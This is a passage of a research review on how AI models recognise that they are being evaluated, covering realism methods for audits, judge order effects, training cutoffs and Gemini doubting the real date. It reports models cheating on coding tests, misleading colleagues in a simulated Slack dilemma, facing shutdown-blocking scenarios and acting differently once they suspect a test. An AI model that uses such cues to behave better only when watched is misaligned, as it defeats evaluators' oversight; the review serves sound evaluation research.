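Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, two to three years before the traffic they were used to predict. A model released in 2026 has knowledge of many events that happened after those conversations. The moderate loss of accuracy suggests that this mismatch does not ruin forecasts about ordinary chat.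 It is unclear how much of the loss came from outdated facts, because people's use of chatbots also changed over the same period.

WildChat is a poor substitute when the model being tested is an agent. In six categories linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found forecast errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, although hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average.

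One advantage of public conversations is that anyone can replay the same ones with models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies.

### Putting real parts into invented tests

Evaluators without a developer's recordings can still copy parts of a deployment. To imitate Claude Code, Souly and colleagues intercepted the program's requests to Anthropic and copied its tools, its pattern of requests and the way it manages context. They then took logs of Claude Code sessions from inside UK AISI, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks through the imitation. They gave each model a real transcript and an imitated one and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

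A small team with no access to customers' conversations came close to matching real transcripts, at least for everyday coding. But the real transcripts all came from one organisation and one model, so the comparison covers only a small part of real use.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports the Anthropic experiment in which real coding materials raised the realism win rate to 32.8%. The researchers gave the materials to Petri's "auditor", the model that plays the user and the tools. In each scenario, a coding agent had to fix a bug and faced a test that no honest fix could pass. One scenario used a real bug from the plotting library Matplotlib.

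The extra realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the tests. With it, the judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think the richer environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of. A real codebase brings thousands of facts into the scenario, and every invented tool response has to agree with them.

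DISH (Deployment Imitating SWE-agent Harness) places the tested model inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The agent supplies its own system prompt, tools and automatic reminders, so any date or version number it inserts is one a real user could see. An auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' responses, which can contradict what the agent supplies. In 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate for all five models tested but hardly changed how often they mentioned being tested.

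Evaluators can combine DISH with critique refinement to improve the invented parts. The auditor drafts a message or tool response, the tested model criticises its realism, the auditor revises it, and the tested model picks the more convincing version. In tests without DISH, this roughly tripled the win rate for three of four models and halved the rate at which the models mentioned being tested. Win rates stayed below 50% even with both methods. Critique refinement also relies on the tested model's honesty, since the model could approve a draft with an obvious flaw in order to recognise the test.

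In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) take a real coding session from a public dataset, cut it at a natural point, and have an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, so only the end of the session is invented. The auditor steers the session towards a temptation. In one scenario, the system rejects the agent's password while a colleague's working password is in a nearby file.

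These continuations had a realism win rate of 42% against a separate set of real sessions, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri audits built from scratch. This is encouraging for outside evaluators because the method needs no private data. But the comparison used only ten original sessions, and the judge read the real beginning along with the invented end. Almost all the variation in win rates came from differences between the original sessions, so the real beginnings probably explain much of the continuations' win rate.

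Mistakes can still appear where the invented part begins. In 5 of 900 audits, the model raised the possibility that it was in a test. In one of these, the auditor made up an identifier for a file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote that the identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". Replays are meant to avoid this kind of factual mismatch, but the auditor introduced one within three exchanges.

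### Order effects in the realism win rate

Many of these results depend on the realism win rate, which is sensitive to which transcript the judge sees first. In an experiment with ten invented and ten real transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the invented one 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge in Kissane and colleagues' main results.

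Balancing the order does not fully solve this. Suppose that in a fraction *b* of comparisons the judge picks the second transcript whatever it contains, and that in the rest it picks the invented one with probability *w*. If each transcript comes second half the time, the measured win rate is:

measured win rate = b/2 + (1 − b) × w

If *w* is 5% and *b* is 40%, the measured win rate is 23%, so the test appears to fool the judge more than four times as often as it would fool an unbiased one.

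The same experiment found such a gap. When the judges scored each transcript separately for realism, no invented transcript got a higher average score than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When they instead compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the invented ones won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

This makes a win rate near 50% weaker evidence of realism, but it affects comparisons between methods less. If *b* is the same for two methods, the order effect shrinks the measured difference between them and can't create one. It also can't explain most of OpenAI's result. Before the simulator had its aids, OpenAI's judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. Since *b*/2 can't be larger than the measured win rate, order decided at most 23% of those comparisons.

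### Tasks that nobody has recorded

Old conversations can't show what a model will do with powers that earlier models never had. A company that plans to let an agent make payments for the first time has no recordings of an agent doing so. OpenAI warns that its results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

Evaluators then have to invent the task, and real materials help much less. Kissane and colleagues tried a scenario in which a coding agent learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to block its own shutdown. Even with real prompts and codebases, the win rate was close to 0%. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. Souly and colleagues had the same difficulty with their sabotage scenarios.

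Some of this suspicion would also arise in real use. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real users' transcripts with each other, it rated the ones with harmful requests as the least realistic.

Lim and Neo avoid the problem by choosing small temptations that come up in ordinary programming, such as the colleague's password. That makes their audits believable, but a model's choice about a password may not predict what it would do if it had a chance to sabotage safety research.

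## The view that factual slips matter little

The third view is that models recognise tests mainly by signs other than wrong facts, and that they often carry on as before even when they notice something artificial. It starts from cases like Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, which models often recognised as tests by their high stakes.

### From a slip to a changed result

A wrong date distorts a test result only if the model notices the mismatch, infers that it is in a test, and acts differently because of that inference. The model may not complete all three steps. It may never compare the date with anything, it may attribute the mismatch to a typo, or it may decide that the whole company is fictional and do the job as it would have anyway. Donnelly and colleagues describe a similar distinction in other researchers' work, between how recognisable a test is and how prone a model is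 to act on recognising it.

A slip also adds nothing if the model would have suspected a test without it. The average effect of a slip on the measured rate of misbehaviour is therefore:

change in measured rate = u × n × i × d

Here *u* is the share of runs in which the model would otherwise suspect nothing, *n* is the probability that it notices the slip, *i* is the probability that noticing leads it to infer that it is being tested, and *d* is the change in its misbehaviour rate after that inference.

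Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task alone reveals the test in 80% of runs, so *u* is 20%. If *n* is 50%, *i* is 40% and suspicion lowers misbehaviour by 30 percentage points, the slip lowers the measured rate by only 1.2 points. If a more ordinary task revealed the test in only 10% of runs, *u* would be 90% and the same slip would lower the measured rate by 5.4 points. Factual slips could therefore matter little in most current tests but matter more in tests with more realistic tasks.

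### Signs other than facts

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to make Petri's audits more realistic by improving only the user's messages. They gave Petri's auditor a tool for writing them. The auditor described each message, and a base model with many real WildChat messages in its prompt wrote it. The researchers ran ten audits of up to 30 turns on each of five scenarios that test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the audits with real WildChat conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation.

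The tool raised the average realism win rate of the first message from 23% to 47%, but the win rate of whole audits didn't improve.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21% without it. But it kept citing two other signs, harmful subject matter and stories that developed too neatly. For instance, it remarked that people in a real mental health crisis rarely follow such a tidy narrative.

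A neat story is stronger evidence of a test than harmful subject matter, which also comes up in real use. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited harmful subject matter but rarely a neat story. Evaluators who want to improve these audits would probably gain more from changing how the conversation develops than from changing its subject.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about factual slips. The researchers improved the style of the messages but not their factual accuracy, and a chat about someone's feelings contains few facts to check. They also didn't measure whether the tested model behaved differently.

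*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* makes a similar claim about agents. It surveys open-weight models in scenarios where an agent could act against the people it works for, and concludes that awareness of being evaluated depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. Removing "metacognitive instructions" (instructions about the model's own thinking) from the system prompt eliminated this awareness even in capable models. In those scenarios, the evaluators' instructions aroused more suspicion than the details of the setting.

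A model's account of why something looks like a test is poor evidence on this question. Igor Ivanov, a researcher who builds alignment tests, has observed informally that a model may give completely different reasons when asked twice about the same prompt. Likewise, the reasons given by the judge in the sycophancy experiment may not be the ones that decided its verdict.

### Agents that notice the clock

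In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) distinguish agents that notice something artificial from agents that suspect a test. Their agents work in a simulated company's Slack workspace, where they divide two tasks among four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them must work with him. The system prompt forbids the agents from revealing anything private, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Alice's agent can mislead its colleagues, reveal her secret, refuse to explain, or give up what she wants.

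Taraz and colleagues ran this 70 times with seven open-weight models. Each run had five agents, so they had the reasoning of 350 agents to examine. A judge first flagged 140 of them as aware of a test. Many of the flagged sentences turned out to be accurate descriptions of the agent's own position, for example that it only wakes up when a message arrives. Once the researchers had removed these, they got the following results, with the last column covering only Alice's and Carol's agents:

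| What the agent's reasoning contains | Agents | Share that misled colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the situation, people or data as constructed | 90 (26%) | 34 of 41 (83%) |
| Notices only that the environment is simulated | 38 (11%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Neither | 222 (63%) | 66 of 89 (74%) |

About 85% of the remarks by agents in the middle row concerned the clock, which moved forward with each tool call. One agent calculated that waiting four minutes would take about 48 calls. It had noticed something that could not happen in a real office, but it only used this for planning and did not consider what it meant.

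Models vary a lot in how often they go from the first step to the second. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 suspicious agents, while GLM models accounted for 30 of the 38 that noticed only the simulated environment.

Of the 90 suspicious agents, 73 reasoned about what the situation was for, which supports the first claim. But 58 treated the people, the world or the data as made up, often because of an odd detail. A small slip can be enough on its own to make an agent suspicious. Six of the nine suspicious Qwen3.8-Flash agents counted as suspicious only because they had blamed a strange message or timestamp on the simulation.

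The same model can be far less suspicious in a different task. *Trilemma* classed 68% of the agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro as suspicious. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) searched 35,095 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that none explicitly referred to a benchmark, test or experiment, and 0.01% included remarks that tool results looked mocked or simulated. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because one counts agents and the other counts pieces of reasoning, and a word search misses more than a judge does. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an awkward dilemma arouses much more suspicion than an artificial tool.

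On the second claim, suspicious agents misled their colleagues more often than unaware ones, by 9 percentage points. Treating each agent as an independent observation gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −6 to +23 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because agents in the same run influence each other. Taraz and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a large effect but not a modest one in either direction. Only ten of Alice's and Carol's agents noticed the simulated environment and nothing else, which is too few to say much about them.

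This comparison also can't show what suspicion causes, because agents weren't randomly assigned to be suspicious. An agent that reasons longer about its dilemma has more chances both to mention a test and to think of a misleading excuse.

Suspicion would not necessarily make an agent more honest here. One agent guessed that passing the test meant not revealing the problem with Bob in public. An agent that believes this has a reason to invent an excuse to keep the secret. If it had guessed that the test was about honesty, it might have done the opposite. Whether a model takes the third step, and in which direction, depends on what it thinks the evaluator is looking for.

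### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

In the simulated habitat described earlier, an attacker sends messages to try to persuade the agent to switch off the crew's life support. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* reports that Grok 4.7 called its environment a simulation in 75% of episodes before the attack began, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6. When the system prompt presented the attacker's messages as the agent's own assignment, Grok 4.7 cut off life support in all six episodes, and in five of them it had first called the environment a simulation. Grok 4.6 cut it off in all ten of its episodes with this kind of attack.

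The two models differed greatly in how often they identified the simulation, but they behaved almost identically. Because both gave in to the attack every time, the test could not show whether one was more resistant than the other. The attack also claimed that the habitat was a rehearsal and that the crew were part of the exercise. A model that already believed it was in a simulation may have accepted this more easily, so noticing the simulation may have made the test result look worse rather than better.

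Some researchers skip the first two steps and tell the model that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how much models' values bias their answers. In one experiment, the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias and made almost all the models mention evaluation more often.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) found a much smaller effect. It examines whether agents keep accurate notes about who has authorised what. Telling the models about the evaluation reduced their error rate by 1.59 percentage points on average, but the median effect was zero. The effect on individual models ranged from 4.17 points worse to 9.72 points better.

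The difference may arise because a model can easily hide a bias once it knows someone is looking for it, but can't avoid a careless mistake just by knowing it is being tested. If so, factual slips would matter more in tests of what a model chooses to do than in tests of how well it performs a task. In both cases, a wrong date would probably have a smaller effect than an open announcement, since the model must first notice the date and interpret it.

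Experiments that change how realistic the test looks have also produced conflicting results. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. In one version of its results, deceptive answers fell by about 25% and refusals rose by about 13%. The models behaved worse when the prompts looked like tests, while the usual worry is that they behave better. A rewrite can also change how harmful or serious a request sounds, so the effect may not come from realism alone.

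Kissane and colleagues used real codebases and system prompts to make audits look more realistic, but this didn't significantly change how often the model cheated. Ivanov made a realistic benchmark of his own less realistic, and the models' behaviour didn't change either. He adds that another paper tried something similar and did find a change in behaviour.

Steering a model's awareness from the inside can change its behaviour in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this steering had significant effects on safety behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. Together with OpenAI and Apollo Research's finding on covert behaviour, this is good evidence that suspicion is not always harmless. The null results hold only for particular models and behaviours, so an evaluator testing for covert sabotage can't rely on *Trilemma* to dismiss a factual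 slip.

Some evaluators treat a model's suspicion that it is being tested as a problem even without evidence that it changed the model's behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### When a model notices and says nothing

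Much of the evidence for this view comes from counting what models write in their reasoning, which can miss much of what they recognise. In the UK AISI comparison of two Claude models cited earlier, Donnelly and colleagues report that unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% in the older model to 2.3% in the newer one, even though the newer model recognised more tests when asked. Counting only those mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware.

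Asking a model whether it is being tested can itself make it suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether agents help to cover up crimes, added an instruction to say whether the situation was a test, and the transcripts showed that models took this instruction as a sign of one. Direct questions may therefore overstate awareness, while unprompted mentions give a lower bound.

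The comparison in *Trilemma* would also be weaker if some of the 222 agents in its last row suspected a test without saying so. The suspicious and unaware groups would then be more alike than they seemed, and any real effect of suspicion would look smaller than it is.

Researchers have tried to get around this by reading a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a probe to Llama 3.3 70B. The probe classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as test-like. The lowest figure came from a set of short prompts that resembled real situations.

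Heidari and colleagues compared the internal activity of six open-weight models with what they wrote. At the best layer of each model, a probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses.

The probe may be measuring something other than silent awareness. Its scores barely predicted which responses would mention a test, and in four of the six models they predicted this less well than a random direction in the model's activity. The test prompts also differed from the real ones in topic, style and length. If a probe responds to the style of a benchmark question, that shows that the model represents the style, not that it believes it is being tested.

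Donnelly and colleagues checked such methods against a model whose awareness they could partly observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of internal readout. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

In a set of agentic scenarios, the trained model added the sign in only 0.4% of cases, even when the system prompt told it that it was in an evaluation. It is therefore little help in judging how much factual slips matter in long tasks with tools, where a model has the most facts to check.

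A model may notice a wrong date without mentioning it, so supporters of the third view can't use a transcript that never mentions the error to show that the model missed it. Researchers also can't yet measure how often models notice wrong dates without saying so, which leaves critics of the view without a rate to cite.

### Changing one fact

An experiment could settle much of this by changing a single fact and measuring both the model's suspicion and its behaviour. The purchasing test for the bicycle-light company would suit this. The system prompt would correctly give 14 July 2026 as a Tuesday in one version and wrongly give it as a Wednesday in the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the manager's holiday and the model's incentive to split the order. Changing the date to 14 August would not work, because it would also change the task.

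The researchers would assign runs to the two versions at random and record each step separately:

- whether the model mentions the wrong weekday
- whether it suspects a test, both unprompted and when asked afterwards
- whether it splits the order

Asking the question afterwards might itself make a model suspicious, but it would do so in both versions. The difference in answers would still be informative unless nearly every model said it was in a test.

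A third version could change a harmless detail, such as the time of day, to show how much behaviour varies when the prompt changes without creating a mismatch. The researchers could also run every version twice, once with an obvious sign of testing and once without. If slips matter more when there are no obvious signs, the wrong weekday should have a larger effect in the runs without one.

The experiment would need about 200 runs per version to detect a fall in misbehaviour from 20% to 10%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a fall to 15% would take about 900 runs per version. The smaller effect is more likely, since only some runs would get through all three steps.

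No published study appears to have done this with a date or any other fact that a model could check. *Value Leakage* comes close because it adds one note and measures both stated awareness and behaviour, but the model can read in the note that there is a test. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed only the stated year, but they measured verb tenses. The habitat study corrected several slips at once and recorded what the agents wrote, so it can't separate the effect of the frozen clock from that of the placeholder names.

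## Whether a training cutoff helps a model spot a fake present

How much a training cutoff helps a model to recognise a test depends on the date the evaluator gives the scenario.

### Three places to put the date

Suppose an evaluator tests Claude Opus 5 in early October 2026. Anthropic (2026) gives this model a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and a release date of July 2026. The evaluator could set the purchasing scenario at the bicycle-light company in any of three periods:

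| Date in the scenario | What the model can check from memory | True material the evaluator can copy | Could a real session have this date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 (before the cutoff) | Most well-known facts, including what happened next | News, prices and software releases for the whole period | No, because the model did not exist yet |
| September 2026 (between the cutoff and today) | Only whether the scenario follows plausibly from what it knew in May | The same, right up to the scenario's date | Yes |
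| March 2027 (after today) | The same as for September | Nothing from the last five months | Yes, if Anthropic still offers the model |

A date in March 2026 is the easiest for the evaluator to simulate, because every exchange rate and news story is on record. But it is also the only one of the three dates that is strong evidence of a test by itself, however accurate the rest of the scenario is. It isn't proof, because a real computer's clock can be wrong and a real user can ask the model to pretend it is March 2026.

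If a scenario is dated September 2026, the model's memory is much less useful. The model can still catch an email that describes the football World Cup final as upcoming, because it learned in training that the final was due in July. It can't tell whether the company's software is up to date or whether the exchange rate is right. The evaluator can copy both from the real world, and a real session could have the same date. Most scenarios are therefore best set between the cutoff and today.

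This period is often short. Evaluators do much of their work before a model's release, and Opus 5 came out about two months after its cutoff. An evaluator who wanted a scenario to unfold over six months would have had to start it before the cutoff. This works as long as the scenario's current date falls after the cutoff, but the early events then have to agree with what the model learned in training.

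If a scenario is set in March 2027, the evaluator has to invent everything that happens after October. Without tools, the model can't check these invented events any better than real ones from September, because both come after its training data. It can only look for contradictions within the scenario. Such dates are also worth testing because customers use models long after release. If an evaluator never sets a scenario in the future, the model can tell from a late date alone that it is in real use, a gap that *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* warns about.

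### Whether models know their own cutoff

To recognise that the current date cannot be March 2026, Opus 5 would have to know that its training data runs past that month. Models tend to place their cutoffs too early. *LLMLagBench* lists 23 models whose developers declared a cutoff. When asked for their cutoffs, 17 of them gave an earlier date than the developer and the other 6 gave the same date. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave April 2024, although Anthropic's date is January 2025.

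A model that makes this mistake may see nothing odd in a scenario set before its cutoff. If Claude Sonnet 4 believes that its data ends in April 2024, a scenario set in September 2024 looks like ordinary use five months later. The model has some knowledge from September 2024 and after, but it would have to notice this and infer that its cutoff is later than it believed.

Models also seem to be worse at rejecting information that is too recent for the question than information that is out of date. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EvolveBench* with facts that change over time. When they asked who held a post on a past date and supplied a paragraph about the current holder, accuracy fell by an average of 48% across the five models they compared. When they asked who holds the post now and supplied a paragraph about a former holder, it fell by an average of 18%.

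An evaluator can forget to update an old fact, which resembles the second version, or mistakenly include a recent fact in a scenario set in the past, which resembles the first. The results suggest that models would accept the recent fact more readily. But Zhu and colleagues graded the answers to questions, so a model could have noticed the odd paragraph and still used it. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

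### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A model has less information about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier years, partly because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. If a government passes a law in April, newspapers report it that week, but legal guides, court cases and encyclopedia entries follow over several years. Training data that ends in May includes only the first few articles.

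Another reason is that a recent collection of web pages contains many old ones. *Dated Data* measured how well models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, and treated the month each model predicted best as its effective cutoff. The training data for the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models' effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in 2019 because older copies elsewhere in the data outweighed the new one.

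Training in stages may also play a part. *LLMLagBench* scores models' answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, to find dates when a model's scores suddenly fall. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. It declined to answer 29% of questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model mainly on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer material.

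That explanation is doubtful for the first fall. In the benchmark's results, at least eleven models from nine developers have their first fall on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training with data from the same fortnight. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in a public web archive that all the companies used, would explain the shared dates better. The second fall is more informative because its date varies between models and is usually close to the declared cutoff.

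How much a model knows also depends on the subject. Zhu and colleagues found that models correctly answered about 80% of questions about heads of state, but only 56% of those about companies and 26% of those about other organisations. An evaluator should therefore take more care with a president's name than with a charity director's, because a model that doesn't know who the director is can infer almost nothing from the name about whether the scenario is real.

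### How old a model's knowledge is at release

Developers publish training cutoffs, but the dates don't always mean the same thing. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on data through July 2025 but describes its knowledge as most reliable through January 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for customers, gives one date per model and appears to mix training-data dates with reliable-knowledge dates. It gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is when that model's training data ends. It gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is the end of that model's reliable knowledge, since Anthropic's *Models overview* lists its training data as ending in January 2026.

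Three of the dates in the table below come from third parties, and the rest come from the developers. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* gives the release date of Sonnet 4.5, and LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* gives both dates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (all training data) | September 2025 | 8 months or 2 months |
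| GPT-5.5 Instant | August 2025 | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |

A gap of two to eight months therefore seems normal at release, and it grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic's latest gaps are at the short end. A short gap means a real session contains less that is new to the model, but it also leaves the evaluator less true material from after the training cutoff.

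### Gemini 3 and the real present

If models reasoned well about their training cutoffs, they would expect the real world to contain news they had never heard of. Several users have reported that Google's Gemini models instead treat the real present as fake. People shared these individual reports because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

The best-known example comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, the model's training data went only to the end of 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. It accused him of making them with AI and described supposed flaws as evidence. He then realised he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model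 found the same news, accepted the date and apologised.

The model's suspicion had some basis, since a user can type any date and paste in any article, and people do try to trick chatbots. Its worse mistake was to find "dead giveaways" of fakery in genuine images. It interpreted the evidence to fit the date it had already assumed, so more evidence of the same kind would not have helped.

That month, a post on the forum LessWrong also described Gemini 3 as prone to mistaking ordinary use for an evaluation. Three months later, Jeff Kaufman, who uses several AI models at work, published further examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). His version of Gemini 3 had search switched on. The questions were ordinary ones about current events, and he read the model's reasoning as well as its answers:

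- Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model reasoned that news from 2026 about a second Trump term looked like satire or an alternate reality.
- Asked for the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional future products, although both were on sale.
- Asked about a programme that the vice president had hosted, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it.
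- Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as though it were news.

In the third example, the model also took the date as evidence that the session wasn't real. Its instructions correctly gave the current time as 12 February 2026, and it reasoned that this "further supports" the idea of a test. So neither search nor an accurate date always settled whether a session was real, although search had done so for Karpathy. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it took timestamps from 2026 as a sign of a fake environment.

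Earlier Gemini models had the same trouble. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum from around April 2025, reports that the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's computer, so the mismatch did not lead it to suspect a test. When the user pointed out the mistake, the model apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

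In another forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but then criticised the user's document for describing fires in January 2025 as past events. Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their study of verb tenses.

### Where date confusion comes from

A gap between cutoff and release can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out about eight months after the end of their reliable knowledge, and neither is known for arguing about the year. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, examines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a possible cause. In SFT, a developer trains a model to imitate example responses, often written by an older model.

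The researchers first built a test for date confusion. They gave Gemini 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026, and had another model check whether Gemini's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. The score was the share of responses that expressed this doubt.

They then separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the responses. They took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't have date confusion. They collected four sets of responses to these prompts and fine-tuned a copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. None of the copies had been fine-tuned before. One set was the original responses in Olmo's data, which two other open models had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

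Date confusion persisted in the copy that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses but not in the one that learned from Olmo's, and the results with Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern. All four copies had the same underlying model, memory of the world and prompts. Only the example responses differed, so they must have caused most of the difference in date confusion. The copies' scores were lower than those of the models they learned from, but roughly followed them.

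Google DeepMind next asked which responses mattered. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then picked out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date, about 7% of the total, and tried three changes:

- With Gemini's responses to those 734 prompts and Olmo's to the rest, the copy showed date confusion.
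- With Olmo's responses to those prompts and Gemini's to the rest, it did not.
- With those prompts deleted and Gemini's responses to the rest, date confusion remained almost as strong as before.

The first two results show that a small set of examples can both create and remove the behaviour. A random 7% of the responses would have made little difference. The third result is surprising, because deleting the examples that teach a behaviour is the obvious way to remove it. The copy could apparently still learn the habit from Gemini's other responses, in a form that nobody has identified. The researchers suggest that doubting the date fits the general character that the remaining responses convey. The copy falls back on that character unless some examples show it what to do instead.

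The researchers also swapped the responses to 2,327 prompts where one response mentioned possibly being in a simulation. This changed date confusion no more than they expected. Doubting the date and suspecting a simulation may therefore be partly separate habits, though they appear together in Kaufman's examples. An automated grader chose these prompts. It selected a fifth or more of ordinary prompts, which is a suspiciously large share, so it may have counted harmless uses of the idea.

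These experiments used small fine-tuning runs and tested only requests for summaries. They are still likely to be relevant to the Gemini that people use. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that production versions of two Gemini models behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests to versions that had gone through fine-tuning but no later training.

The problem may extend beyond Gemini. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post reported a quick comparison in which responses from Google's open Gemma models showed only slightly more doubt about the date than those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. Since developers often train new models on older models' responses, date confusion could pass from one generation to the next even when each new model has a more recent cutoff.

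### What a mismatch tells a confused model

Suppose a confused model finds something wrong with the date in 60% of tests and 50% of real sessions (these numbers are invented). By the earlier odds formula, a model that started with a 10% belief that it was in a test should raise this only to about 12% after finding such a problem. A model that calls its search results "almost certainly simulated" is claiming far more than its evidence supports.

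The model may still act on the false belief, as Mythos 5 may have done when it targeted a real software maintainer. Kaufman's examples were much milder. He found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it spent a lot of time and text getting there.

Whether such beliefs make a test misleading depends on how often the model has them in real use as well. Let *f* be the share of sessions that a model treats as fictional, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those sessions, and *b* its rate in sessions that it treats as real. If *a* and *b* are the same in tests and in deployment, then:

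test rate − deployment rate = (f in tests − f in deployment) × (a − b)

Suppose that the model misbehaves in 30% of sessions it treats as fictional, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and in 10% of the others. The table shows three cases, again with invented numbers:

| Case | Treats tests as fictional | Treats real sessions as fictional | Misbehaves in tests | Misbehaves in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
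| Confused everywhere | 60% | 50% | 22% | 20% |
| Cured only in deployment | 60% | 2% | 22% | 10.4% |
| Cured in both | 10% | 2% | 12% | 10.4% |

The confused model is the most dangerous of the three in deployment, but its test result is nearly accurate. Fixing its confusion only in deployment makes the product safer but the test much less accurate. If suspicion made the model behave better instead, the signs would reverse and the test would make the model look safer than it is. The size of the error would still depend on the difference in *f*. Evaluators therefore have reason to worry about any fix that the developer applies to the product but not to the test.

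### Stating the date

The simplest remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt, as most chat products do. Dates help models judge what they read. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from their misleading paragraphs, GPT-4o answered 40% of questions with a fact from the wrong era, up from 15%.

A model can be given the correct date and treat it as part of the test, as Kaufman's Gemini did. It can also accept the date and still treat last month's events as impossible, as Gemini 2.5 did with the fires.

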